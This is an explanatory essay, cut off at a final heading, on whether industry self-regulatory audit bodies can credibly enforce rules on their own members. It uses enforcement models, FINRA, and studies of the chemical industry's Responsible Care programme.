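# Whether self-regulatory bodies that audit their own members can credibly enforce accountability

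## What a self-regulatory audit body is, and what credible enforcement means

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation that an industry's firms fund or govern. It sets rules for those firms and checks whether they follow them. In the United States, stockbrokers, accountants, chemical manufacturers, hospitals and nuclear power plant operators have all worked under bodies of roughly this kind, some for most of a century. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one for AI developers by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

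Suppose that five firms fund a self-regulatory audit body, and the largest pays a third of its budget. An inspector finds that this firm skipped a required safety test, then signed a form stating that it had run the test. The inspector can report this or describe it as a paperwork problem. The body's board, where the firm has a seat, can impose a penalty or ask for a letter of explanation. If the firm resigns in protest, the body loses a third of its income and much of its standing. What would make the inspector report the violation, or the board impose a penalty?

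Economists call a threat credible when the person who made it would still have reason to carry it out when the time came. Similarly, enforcement is credible when members and outsiders expect it to happen even where it hurts the body, because they can see why the body would go through with it. Some staff may well act out of conscience, but outsiders cannot count on that. The four tests are whether the body detects violations, whether it reports them truthfully, whether it punishes them, and whether it does all this even when the offender is a member it depends on.

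The first three work together, since a firm that weighs only gains and losses will comply only if its expected loss from cheating exceeds its gain. That expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the chances of detection, honest reporting and punishment. The fourth is harder to observe. A body can regularly fine small members and publish a respectable number of cases, but if its largest member never appears among them, an outsider cannot tell whether that firm behaved well or the board was afraid to act against it.

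### Five forms

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the law and economics of the subject, applies the term to a range of arrangements, from private ones that don't use legal rules to systems in which the state enforces rules it has delegated. Five forms within that range differ mainly in what a firm is free to refuse.

The loosest form of self-regulatory body is a trade association with a code of conduct. Australian supermarkets had a code for computerised checkouts, under which a shopper got an item free if the till charged the wrong price (Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*). Companies can choose whether to join or leave an association, but they must obey the law either way, and fear of new law can be the reason they join. In the supermarkets' case, a bill to require a price on every individual item had already reached one Australian parliament.

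Under peer review, members inspect one another. In the United States, for example, accountants from one firm examine a sample of another firm's audits. A firm may volunteer for review, or it may have to accept one as a condition of a licence or professional membership.

A certifier checks a firm, a product or a process against a written standard and states that it conforms. The Forest Stewardship Council, whose label appears on timber and paper, relies on private auditors for this work. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) cites it as an example, along with fishing and fair-trade labels. A forest owner does not have to seek the label, though a large buyer may refuse wood without it. An owner who wants to keep the label has to let the auditors in.

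An accreditor judges whether certifiers are competent and impartial, as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does for British certifiers and laboratories. (Hospitals and universities also use "accreditation" to mean approval of the institution itself.) An accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts, the owner of a labelling scheme or acceptance in the market, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for the field. Whether a certifier needs accreditation therefore depends on who will accept its certificates without it.

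The strictest form is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which has statutory powers and is overseen by a government agency. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes it as overseeing brokers with the industry's money, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A brokerage that deals with the American public must belong to FINRA and can leave only by giving up that business, so the threat to resign, which gave the largest funder its power in the story above, mostly disappears.

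### The audit chain

Whatever form the body takes, a case goes through the same steps: a rule, the choice of an auditor, access, inspection, a report, a decision, a sanction, an appeal and publication. A failure at any step can undo good work at the others.

The rule comes first because an audit, as ISO/IEC uses the term, compares evidence with requirements stated beforehand. Vague requirements weaken every later step. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that where the law demands only "true and fair" company accounts, a defendant can easily find eminent accountants who will call its practices acceptable. Stricter rules can also fail. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a formal result by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard tightens, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected cost of a violation stays about the same. More firms then risk a violation, and past some point the industry's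 overall performance gets worse.

Then the firm, the self-regulatory body or a public agency picks the auditor. In financial auditing, people have fought for decades over who should make that choice. The auditor next needs access to premises, records and staff, but a formal right of access can yield little information. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) reports that an American pharmaceutical company told its officers to answer only the questions government inspectors asked and to volunteer nothing, according to one of its executives, whereas its own compliance staff could ask anyone anything. Good access also allows more thorough inspections. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who found a weak batch of a drug would assume the test was faulty and record full strength, so he periodically slipped understrength samples in among the ordinary ones to see whether the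 staff would catch them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

ISO/IEC treats gathering evidence, reviewing it and deciding what the findings amount to as separate functions, and there is good reason for someone other than the inspector to make the decision. But each handover is also a chance to soften a finding. Without anyone telling an outright lie, a "violation" in the inspector's notebook can become a "deviation" in the draft and an "opportunity for improvement" in the final version.

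Sanctions range from a private letter through fines to expulsion. A voluntary body cannot impose a penalty greater than the value of membership, because the member can resign instead. An appeal protects a firm against error and, since its competitors may sit on the panel, against spite. But it also gives a rich member time and a second chance to wear the body down. Publication is the last step and is easy to neglect. Without it, outsiders cannot apply any of the four tests, and a certificate alone is a poor substitute for the report behind it. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

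### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary sorts audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. In a first-party audit, the firm checks itself, even if it uses an outside consultant whom it controls. A second-party auditor acts for someone with a user's interest, such as a clothing brand that inspects a supplier's factory. ISO/IEC also puts regulators who protect consumers in this class. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

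"Independent" has a narrow meaning in that definition. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and uses "impartiality" for freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. An audit company that takes no orders from its client can be independent in this sense and still lose the client by writing a harsh report. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a 2017 research review by Jodi Short and Toffel, reports that firms typically choose and pay their own for-profit monitors, which gives the monitors reason to play down what they see. It also reports that monitors were more lenient where they had a long relationship with the firm or a chance to sell it other services. The legal scholar Sean O'Connor makes a similar complaint about the audit of listed companies, which is supposed to serve investors. Investors neither hire nor fire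 the auditor, and the audited company's board manages the relationship.

Whether an audit is first-, second- or third-party does not reliably indicate its quality. Using data from a global apparel brand, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that second-party auditors, whom the brand employed, outperformed independent third-party ones. The study covers only one brand, whose managers may have had unusually good reasons to want the truth about their suppliers, but it shows that third-party audits are not always better.

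A body that audits its own members does not fit neatly into this scheme. It resembles a third party because no single member controls it. But its members may control it jointly, and then each audit resembles one by the consultant whom the audited firm controls. The audit's independence depends largely on whether the members' interests diverge when one of them is in trouble.

### For and against, and a middle form

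The case for letting an industry regulate itself begins with the state's shortage of inspectors. Braithwaite reports that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while in 1969 the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers who had not joined, as membership was then optional. He also found that industry inspectors were better placed to see problems. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the health department sent one person for one day a year and the employees knew in advance. However, the dealer figures count inspections without measuring their quality, and the drug inspectors worked for the plant's own head office, which could discipline people who hid things. An industry body has no such power over its members'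 staff. The argument that self-regulation is faster applies even less well to an industry body, because Ayres and Braithwaite expect quick rule changes inside a single firm, which can reach agreement faster than a whole industry. Self-regulation also shifts the cost from the taxpayer to the industry, but they call this a hidden tax and warn that a government short of cash may choose self-regulation even when public enforcement would be cheaper.

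The main argument against self-regulation is about motive. Braithwaite wrote that corporations may be more capable than government of regulating their own business, but are "not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively". A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money or make no difference to it, and a few profitable ones where managers want to set an example to employees. Companies commonly fail to act on recommendations that cost more than that. Evaluators paid by the industry have the same conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to credit ratings paid for by bond issuers, which lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Sanctions are also weak because members can leave. A private code can also displace law, as the checkout code helped Australian retailers move away from the pricing bill. Shoppers may have done well enough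 under that code, since anyone can read a price and claim a free item. But where the public cannot see violations, replacing a statute with a private code leaves it with a promise it cannot check.

Braithwaite proposed a middle form, "enforced self-regulation", in 1982 and developed it with Ayres ten years later. The government orders each firm to write its own rules. An agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups may comment. The firm sets up and pays for an independent inspection unit, and government inspectors mainly check that unit. If management overrules the unit, the unit's director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Ayres and Braithwaite call the scheme "enforced" both because the state requires the firm to regulate itself and because the state can punish the firm for breaking the rules it wrote.

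They distinguish this from coregulation, in which an industry association regulates and government oversees or ratifies its work. An SRO such as FINRA is closer to coregulation. Both arrangements sit in the middle of their enforcement pyramid, which has self-regulation at the base and harsh state punishment at the top. They argue that an agency able to impose the harshest punishments will seldom have to.

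Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a firm's compliance director have a duty to report to a regulatory agency. Their proposal does not extend this duty to the chief inspector of an industry body, but doing so would make it harder for the body to shield its largest funder. An inspector who softened a report would risk prosecution, and if the board settled for a letter of explanation, the agency could still act. The funder could resign from the body but would remain under the agency's jurisdiction. This assumes that the agency reads the reports, understands them and is willing to use its powers against a large company. Ayres and Braithwaite do not claim that their scheme would be desirable in most circumstances.

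## When members have reason to punish one another

### The firm's choice

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the economics of catching and punishing people who break rules, including how large a sanction should be when the state catches violators only some of the time. In a self-regulatory body, the sanction has to be even larger, because an inspector may keep quiet about a violation or a board may decline to act on a report.

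A firm that violates a rule gains g for certain. It loses L if an inspector detects the violation (with probability d), reports it honestly (probability h, given detection) and the body then imposes a sanction (probability s, given an honest report). Its expected profit from violating is therefore g − d × h × s × L. If complying brings it nothing extra, it complies when that figure is negative:

d × h × s × L > g

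In a hypothetical case, skipping a safety test saves a firm $100m, and being sanctioned for it would cost $500m. Inspectors detect 60 percent of such violations and report half of what they detect, and half of their reports lead to a sanction. The chance of a sanction is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected loss is $75m, so the firm does better by cheating. If inspectors instead report 90 percent of what they detect, the chance rises to 0.27 and the expected loss to $135m, so the firm complies, even with the same number of inspectors and the same fine. The firm does better by complying once inspectors report more than two-thirds of the violations they detect.

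Because the three chances multiply, a body that does fairly well at each step can still do badly overall. If each chance is 0.8, their product is about 0.51, and the loss must be nearly twice the gain to deter the firm. The formula also assumes that the firm's managers know the odds and care about the firm's losses. A manager who expects to leave before the audit may not care about either.

A voluntary body can raise the penalty L to compensate for weak detection or timid boards, but L cannot exceed V, the value of membership to the firm after dues, because the firm can resign. This ceiling is the exit limit. If membership is worth $300m, the firm will accept a penalty of at most $300m, and even with honest inspectors its expected loss is 0.27 × $300m = $81m. That is less than the $100m it gains by cheating, so it still cheats. If membership is worth less than $100m, penalties cannot deter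 the violation even if the body catches and punishes every case.

A self-regulatory body can do little through stricter rules if firms can resign to escape punishment. Outsiders can do more, for instance if insurers refuse to cover non-members or a law makes membership compulsory. Publicity can also help, because a published finding stays public after the firm resigns, though the body has to be willing to publish it.

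### The body's choice

The probability s is really a decision by the board. Suppose that the board has proof of a violation. If it punishes the member, it loses D, the dues and cooperation that the member withdraws. If it covers up, it loses nothing unless outsiders later find out, which happens with probability r and does the body harm H. A board that weighs only these things punishes when

r × H > D

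With H = $50m and D = $10m, the board will punish only if r exceeds 0.2. At r = 0.1, a cover-up has an expected cost of $5m, half the cost of punishing, so the board will always cover up. At r = 0.3, the expected cost is $15m, so the board will always punish. In the earlier illustration with honest inspectors, this increase in r would raise s from 0 to 1 and the firm's expected loss from nothing to $270m.

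A modest amount of outside detection can therefore have a large effect inside the body. A journalist, a whistleblower or a government back-check (a second inspection of a sample of audited sites) can make a cover-up too risky for the board without catching many violators. Inspectors who expect a second inspection also have more reason to report honestly, so h may rise along with s.

This depends on H as well. If outsiders don't react when they learn of a cover-up, H is close to zero and exposure changes nothing. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King, who has studied several self-regulatory programmes, argues that self-governance will fulfil its potential only if stakeholders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. If D exceeds H, no value of r is high enough to make punishing a member worthwhile. A board that would lose $60m in support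 by punishing its largest member, but only $50m from a scandal, will protect that member even if exposure is certain.

Outsiders cannot estimate s by counting the body's cases, either. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that different levels of monitoring can produce the same number of detections. A strict monitor might deter most firms and catch ten of the twelve that still cheat, while a lax one might catch ten of a hundred.

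### Why a body may choose to look less often

A self-regulatory body may also be lax when no offender is threatening to leave. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows that rare investigations can let the body's members charge more.

In their model, a customer gives an agent, such as a broker, money to invest. The return is either high or low, and only the agent sees which, so the agent can report a low return and keep the difference. To keep the agent honest, the customer can promise a success fee for reporting a high return, and an SRO can investigate some reports of low returns and fine agents who lied. The fine is limited because agents start with no wealth, so the less often the SRO investigates, the larger the success fee must be. Because the SRO serves its members, who earn the fee, it investigates less often than customers would want.

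How much less the SRO investigates depends on what else customers can do with their money. If they all have the same alternative, the SRO cuts investigations until the fee takes all of the investment's return above that alternative. If their alternatives differ, a high fee drives some of them away, and the SRO has to balance the size of the fee against the number of customers. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), adds that the SRO sets lower penalties than customers would, and that cheaper investigations might even lead it to investigate less.

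No agent in this model cheats, because customers pay enough to prevent it. Lax enforcement therefore harms customers through high prices. People who live beside a chemical plant have no contract with it and cannot offer it a success fee, so lax enforcement would more likely expose them to more violations.

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that acts for customers, sees how often the SRO investigates, and can carry out more investigations itself. Its investigations cost more than the SRO's, and customers pay for them. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, give the model numerical values. In their main example, an investigation costs the SRO 10 units and the government 40, and each can investigate none, 32 percent or 67 percent of the low reports.

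| SRO investigates | SRO's payoff if the government stays out | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 |

Left alone, the SRO investigates 32 percent and earns 17. When the government is ready to step in, investigating 32 percent earns the SRO only 10, because the government's added investigations shrink the success fee and their cost drives customers away. The SRO now does best by investigating 67 percent itself, and the government then has no reason to add investigations, so the threat works without being carried out.

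Van Koten and Ortmann tested this with 168 people in a Prague laboratory, who played the SRO or the government for ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the choices that theory predicts, compared with 11 percent expected from random play. Players in the government role nearly always chose their best reply, while those in the SRO role, who had to think a step ahead, did worse. They conclude that the results support the predictions. That seems a little generous, because at least 40 percent of pairs still didn't make the predicted choices, and the players could see the payoffs, which a real SRO cannot.

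A more serious difficulty is that the government in the model sees how often the SRO really investigates before it decides how to act. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, changed this assumption so that the SRO could announce strict checks and carry out lax ones, which reversed the result. Because the SRO's true rate no longer influences the government's decision, the SRO leaves all the investigating to the government. Laboratory tests again supported the prediction. His remedy is fairly light. Somebody must verify that the SRO carries out the checks it announced, and penalise it if it does not. In the terms used above, inspecting the SRO raises r, while inspecting only its members may leave the government doing the SRO's work.

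Customers may already discipline agents by taking their business away from those with poor records. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, find that an SRO's investigations can crowd out these reputational penalties, leaving agents better off and customers worse off.

### Exposing fraud or hiding it

A self-regulatory body that finds a fraud has to decide whether to expose it. Núñez (2007), in *Can self regulation work?*, models this decision for an SRO whose members sell to consumers. The consumers judge what type of SRO it is from the frauds it exposes.

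He first assumes that nobody takes bribes. The SRO then detects, exposes and deters fraud only if exposure improves its reputation. Exposure may not do so, because consumers who read of a fraud might conclude that fraud is common in the industry rather than that the SRO is vigilant. In that case, the SRO gains nothing by looking for fraud.

Núñez then allows members to bribe the SRO not to expose fraud. Suppose that exposure would gain the SRO $20m in reputation and cost the member $50m in outside punishment (the figures are invented). Any payment between $20m and $50m would leave both better off than exposure would. So a bribe can succeed even when an honest SRO would have exposed the fraud. The bribe could also take the form of continued dues or support for the SRO in a political fight.

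Harsher outside punishment for the member can therefore make a cover-up easier to buy, since the member will pay more to avoid it. Punishing the body for hiding the fraud has the opposite effect, because the body will demand more to stay silent. This is a reason to attach H to the body itself and not rely only on heavier penalties for its members.

Yet Núñez finds that even a bribed SRO produces more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation. One likely reason is that an SRO has to find fraud before it can sell its silence, and a member who expects to pay for silence gains less from cheating. A related model, *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, instead compares self-regulation with and without the possibility of bribery. When bribery is possible, the likelier outcome has more fraud, along with cover-up and impunity. A corruptible SRO can therefore be better than none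 but much worse than an honest one.

Núñez (2016) extended the analysis to repeated dealings between an SRO and consumers, where concern for its reputation could motivate the SRO to be vigilant. He found five obstacles to any vigilance, but also that public regulation alongside the SRO can strengthen its incentive to monitor. This looks like the opposite of van Koten's result, in which the SRO lets the government take over. Public inspection seems to stimulate private inspection if the SRO has something to lose when public inspectors find what it missed, and to replace it otherwise.

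### Getting ahead of the law

An industry may also restrain itself because it expects a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat this as a contest in which firms move first. Consumers would like stricter rules, but organising and lobbying for them is expensive. If firms voluntarily offer enough restraint, the extra benefit consumers would get from a law falls below the cost of seeking one, and consumers do not lobby.

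For example, suppose that a strict law would be worth $100m to consumers and that they would have to spend $30m to win it. If firms do nothing, the law will pass. They can prevent it by voluntarily providing more than $70m of the same benefit, because the law would then add less than the $30m it costs consumers to win. The cheaper it is for consumers to organise, the more firms have to concede. If organising cost only $10m, firms would have to provide more than $90m.

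Maxwell and colleagues looked for this pattern in releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that a greater threat of regulation led firms to release less. Membership is an imperfect measure because it may also reflect pressure from customers or employees. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which such self-regulation, when it occurs, leaves nobody worse off once the cost of political influence is counted. Consumers get a little less protection but avoid having to campaign for regulation.

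The firms in this model do restrain themselves, but when consumers cannot observe what firms do, a weak programme may be enough to dissuade them from seeking regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking more drastic regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The cheapest way for an industry to head off a law may therefore be a programme with full membership and mild obligations, which make full membership easier to achieve. Once the threat of a law has faded, the body also has less reason to punish its members.

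Pre-empting a law harms the public only if the law would have been better. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* presents a model in which inefficient government regulation is more common than inefficient self-regulation, and political polarisation and populism strengthen the case for self-regulation.

### Shared reputation

Members may have a reason to discipline one another that does not depend on legislators. If outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, they will blame both for what the careless one does. Nuclear operators have described themselves as one another's hostages for this reason. But because the firms share a reputation, each is tempted to leave the work of protecting it to the others.

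Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tested the idea on the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct that members had to accept. Barnett and King compared the periods before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the code, and after the code.

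They searched newspapers for industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 92 that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed over five days from what the overall market's movement would have predicted. The sample had 735 firms. If investors thought one company's accident would bring trouble for the rest, the others' shares should have fallen.

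Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. That loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the code, and was negligible after the code. (Across the whole period, the firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent, and a further 2.6 percent if an employee died.) Shared blame therefore rose after the disaster and fell after the industry organised, as the theory predicts.

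The code seems to have reduced the harm that members' own accidents did to the industry, but it gave members no extra protection from accidents elsewhere. Barnett and King suspect that the cause was communication, since the code required plants to open their doors and explain their risks to neighbours, though they did not measure how much members did this. Compliance rested largely on self-reporting, with little or no punishment, and earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms. An industry can evidently repair its reputation without punishing many of its members.

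The study covers one disaster and one code, so something else that changed around 1990 could account for part of the improvement. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no significant effect of elapsed time. They also found the same benefit after accidents at member firms when they allowed for differences between years. These checks make the result more convincing, but it still concerns investors' fears rather than plant safety.

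It also bears on the exit limit. If non-members enjoy the repaired reputation as much as members do, a firm that resigns loses little of it, and V is low. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) likewise found evidence that chemical firms took part to maintain a general benefit rather than to gain one reserved for participants. It is not entirely clear why they stayed. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, and large ones may have pressed their suppliers to comply, but Barnett and King had only anecdotal evidence of this. They also note that a body may need to enforce its rules weakly to attract members while appearing strict to satisfy everyone else.

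Shared reputation can even make a body more secretive. If publishing a violation frightens the public about the whole industry, it also harms the other members, by an amount S. A board that cares about its members will punish in public only when r × H > D + S. With the earlier figures and S = $10m, r must exceed 0.4 instead of 0.2. A private warning avoids S and may well get the fault fixed, but outsiders cannot tell a body that disciplines its members in private from one that does nothing.

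### When an accident helps rivals

The reputation argument assumes that one firm's trouble harms the other firms in its industry. Barnett and King collect several cases where this happened. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products.

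Yet rivals may pick up the customers a firm loses. Suppose a firm with a fifth of the market has an accident, and its rivals gain customers worth 2.5 percent of the market. If the accident also scares away 2 percent of the rivals' own customers, they lose 1.6 percent of the market (2 percent of their four-fifths) and still gain overall. They break even if it scares away about 3 percent. At 5 percent, they lose 4 percent of the market, which is more than they gained.

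One firm's accident is more likely to hurt its rivals when the firms use similar processes, when outsiders cannot see whose fault it was, and when the hazard is unfamiliar. A small mishap at a nuclear waste site may alarm people more than a train wreck, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. Rivals are more likely to gain when the fault clearly belongs to one firm and customers can easily switch. Barnett and King did not test for such gains, and some firms could have gained even though the average across hundreds of firms was a loss.

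Members who would gain from a competitor's disgrace have a motive to expose its misconduct, but they may also push for punishment that the evidence does not justify. The accused firm will say that they are doing so even when they are not.

### When there are only a few members

A body with a budget of $50m a year and 100 members who pay equal dues loses $0.5m if one member leaves. If exposure would cost it $50m (H), it should punish whenever the risk of exposure (r) exceeds 0.01. With only five members, it would lose $10m if one left, and the threshold would be 0.2. The risk of exposure must be twenty times as high before the smaller body will act, even without counting any cooperation the member might withdraw.

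Having few members also helps. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the harm from failure often falls on the whole industry. A firm bears about a fifth of that harm if it is one of five equal firms, but only a hundredth if it is one of a hundred, so firms in the smaller group have more reason to pay for good inspections. They may also know one another's operations well enough to spot a false report. But they will judge one another repeatedly, and a firm that expects to be judged next year has reason to be lenient now.

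Outsiders can also tell five well-known firms apart more easily than a hundred obscure ones. This weakens the firms' shared reputation and makes it more likely that a scandal at one will benefit the others. But the firms still share an interest in pre-empting legislation, and a small group is better placed to do so. Five firms can all join a programme more easily than a hundred can, and full membership most impressed the subjects in the experiments on voluntary programmes. If one of the five then resigns, the body loses a fifth of its dues and much of its value as a substitute for law. A threat to resign is therefore powerful, unless the firm expects its departure to lead to a new law that would bind it too.

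## Who joins, who writes the rules and whom they exclude

The members of a self-regulatory body usually write the rules that firms must follow to stay in it, and those rules affect which firms join. Strict rules with real inspections put off firms that would have to spend heavily to comply. If the rules are loose, those firms can join and have a say in the next version.

### Who wants a cheap badge

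Suppose an industry's badge of good conduct is worth $10m a year to a clean firm and $15m to a dirty one, which has more critics to placate. Meeting the standard costs the clean firm $2m and the dirty firm $20m. If inspectors check, only the clean firm joins, and outsiders can use the badge to tell the two apart. If nobody checks, either firm can get the badge by filling in forms, which costs $1m. Both join, and the dirty firm gains more ($14m against $9m).

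Economists call this adverse selection. The usual example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to get sick. An insurer that cannot tell them from healthy people ends up with expensive customers. A self-regulatory body could screen its applicants, but one that wants to show legislators a united industry has reason to admit nearly everyone.

Regulators can make membership of a self-regulatory body more valuable by going easier on members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, studied members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct. Members had fewer planned inspections from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and the inspections may also have been more lenient. A plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so better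 behaviour at the time is an unlikely explanation. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, which limits how much protection membership gave. Still, lenient treatment of members gives careless firms another reason to join.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

Trade associations rarely impose environmental codes on their members. Jennifer Nash observes that they have done so only in industries that the public thinks lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry fitted that description. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

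The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

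Outsiders who tried to check on members got little information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that in 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group asked 192 member plants nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association arranged for members to review one another's management systems, but these reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

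King and Lenox examined who had joined and whether joining made a difference. They used data on the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with plants of similar size in the same line of business. In 1990 the firms in the programme were dirtier than comparable firms outside it and tended to work in dirtier lines of business. Large firms and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

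The 1990 comparison is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it may appear. The association dates back to 1872, so many members had presumably joined before membership could help conceal poor environmental performance. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the link between pollution and joining was only about half as strong. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, as King and Lenox acknowledge.

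If a badge that is easy to get attracts polluting firms, a real threat of expulsion should deter them. In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four American trade association programmes. They found signs of adverse selection in programmes without explicit sanctions, while the threat of expulsion seemed to prevent it. However, the study covered only four programmes, and they differed in more than their use of expulsion.

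### What membership did to pollution

King and Lenox found no sign that firms that join a programme because they pollute heavily then clean up faster than other firms. From 1990 to 1996, members' emissions relative to comparable plants improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

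The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led to more improvement among non-members than among members, by turning critics' attention to the firms that had not joined.

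Their study could not fully separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. Its estimates of plant size in earlier years also relied on a figure for yearly changes in output that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, according to an earlier draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

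To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that when a company joins, all of its plants join. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its Louisiana plant then joins too, though nothing has changed in Louisiana. Such pressure on a firm's other plants therefore helps to isolate the effect of membership itself on a plant's pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology developed for New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana, but a well-run company might share it between plants.

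The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years' progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis. It is therefore uncertain how much membership increased pollution, if at all, but neither version, nor the study by King and Lenox, found that members cut their pollution faster than non-members.

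### Why accidents may be different

Membership seems to have reduced accidents, at least in the early years. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that firms had to report to OSHA because at least one person died or three went to hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

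They reached that figure by using regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join, assuming that this pressure did not itself affect accidents. But a firm that overhauls a plant to satisfy pollution inspectors might also make it safer, in which case the method would overstate the programme's effect. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower figure would save the industry $180m a year, but the two estimates are far apart.

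The same programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion injures a firm's own workers, wrecks its equipment and halts production, so a manager who learns a better way to prevent one has reason to use it even if no one is checking. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant, and cutting emissions may cost the firm money. In the compliance condition, the gain from neglecting safety is small or negative, while the gain from continuing to pollute can be large. Workshops and shared advice can therefore improve safety without penalties, but members have to give something up to cut pollution.

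The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early joiners, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### After the auditors arrived

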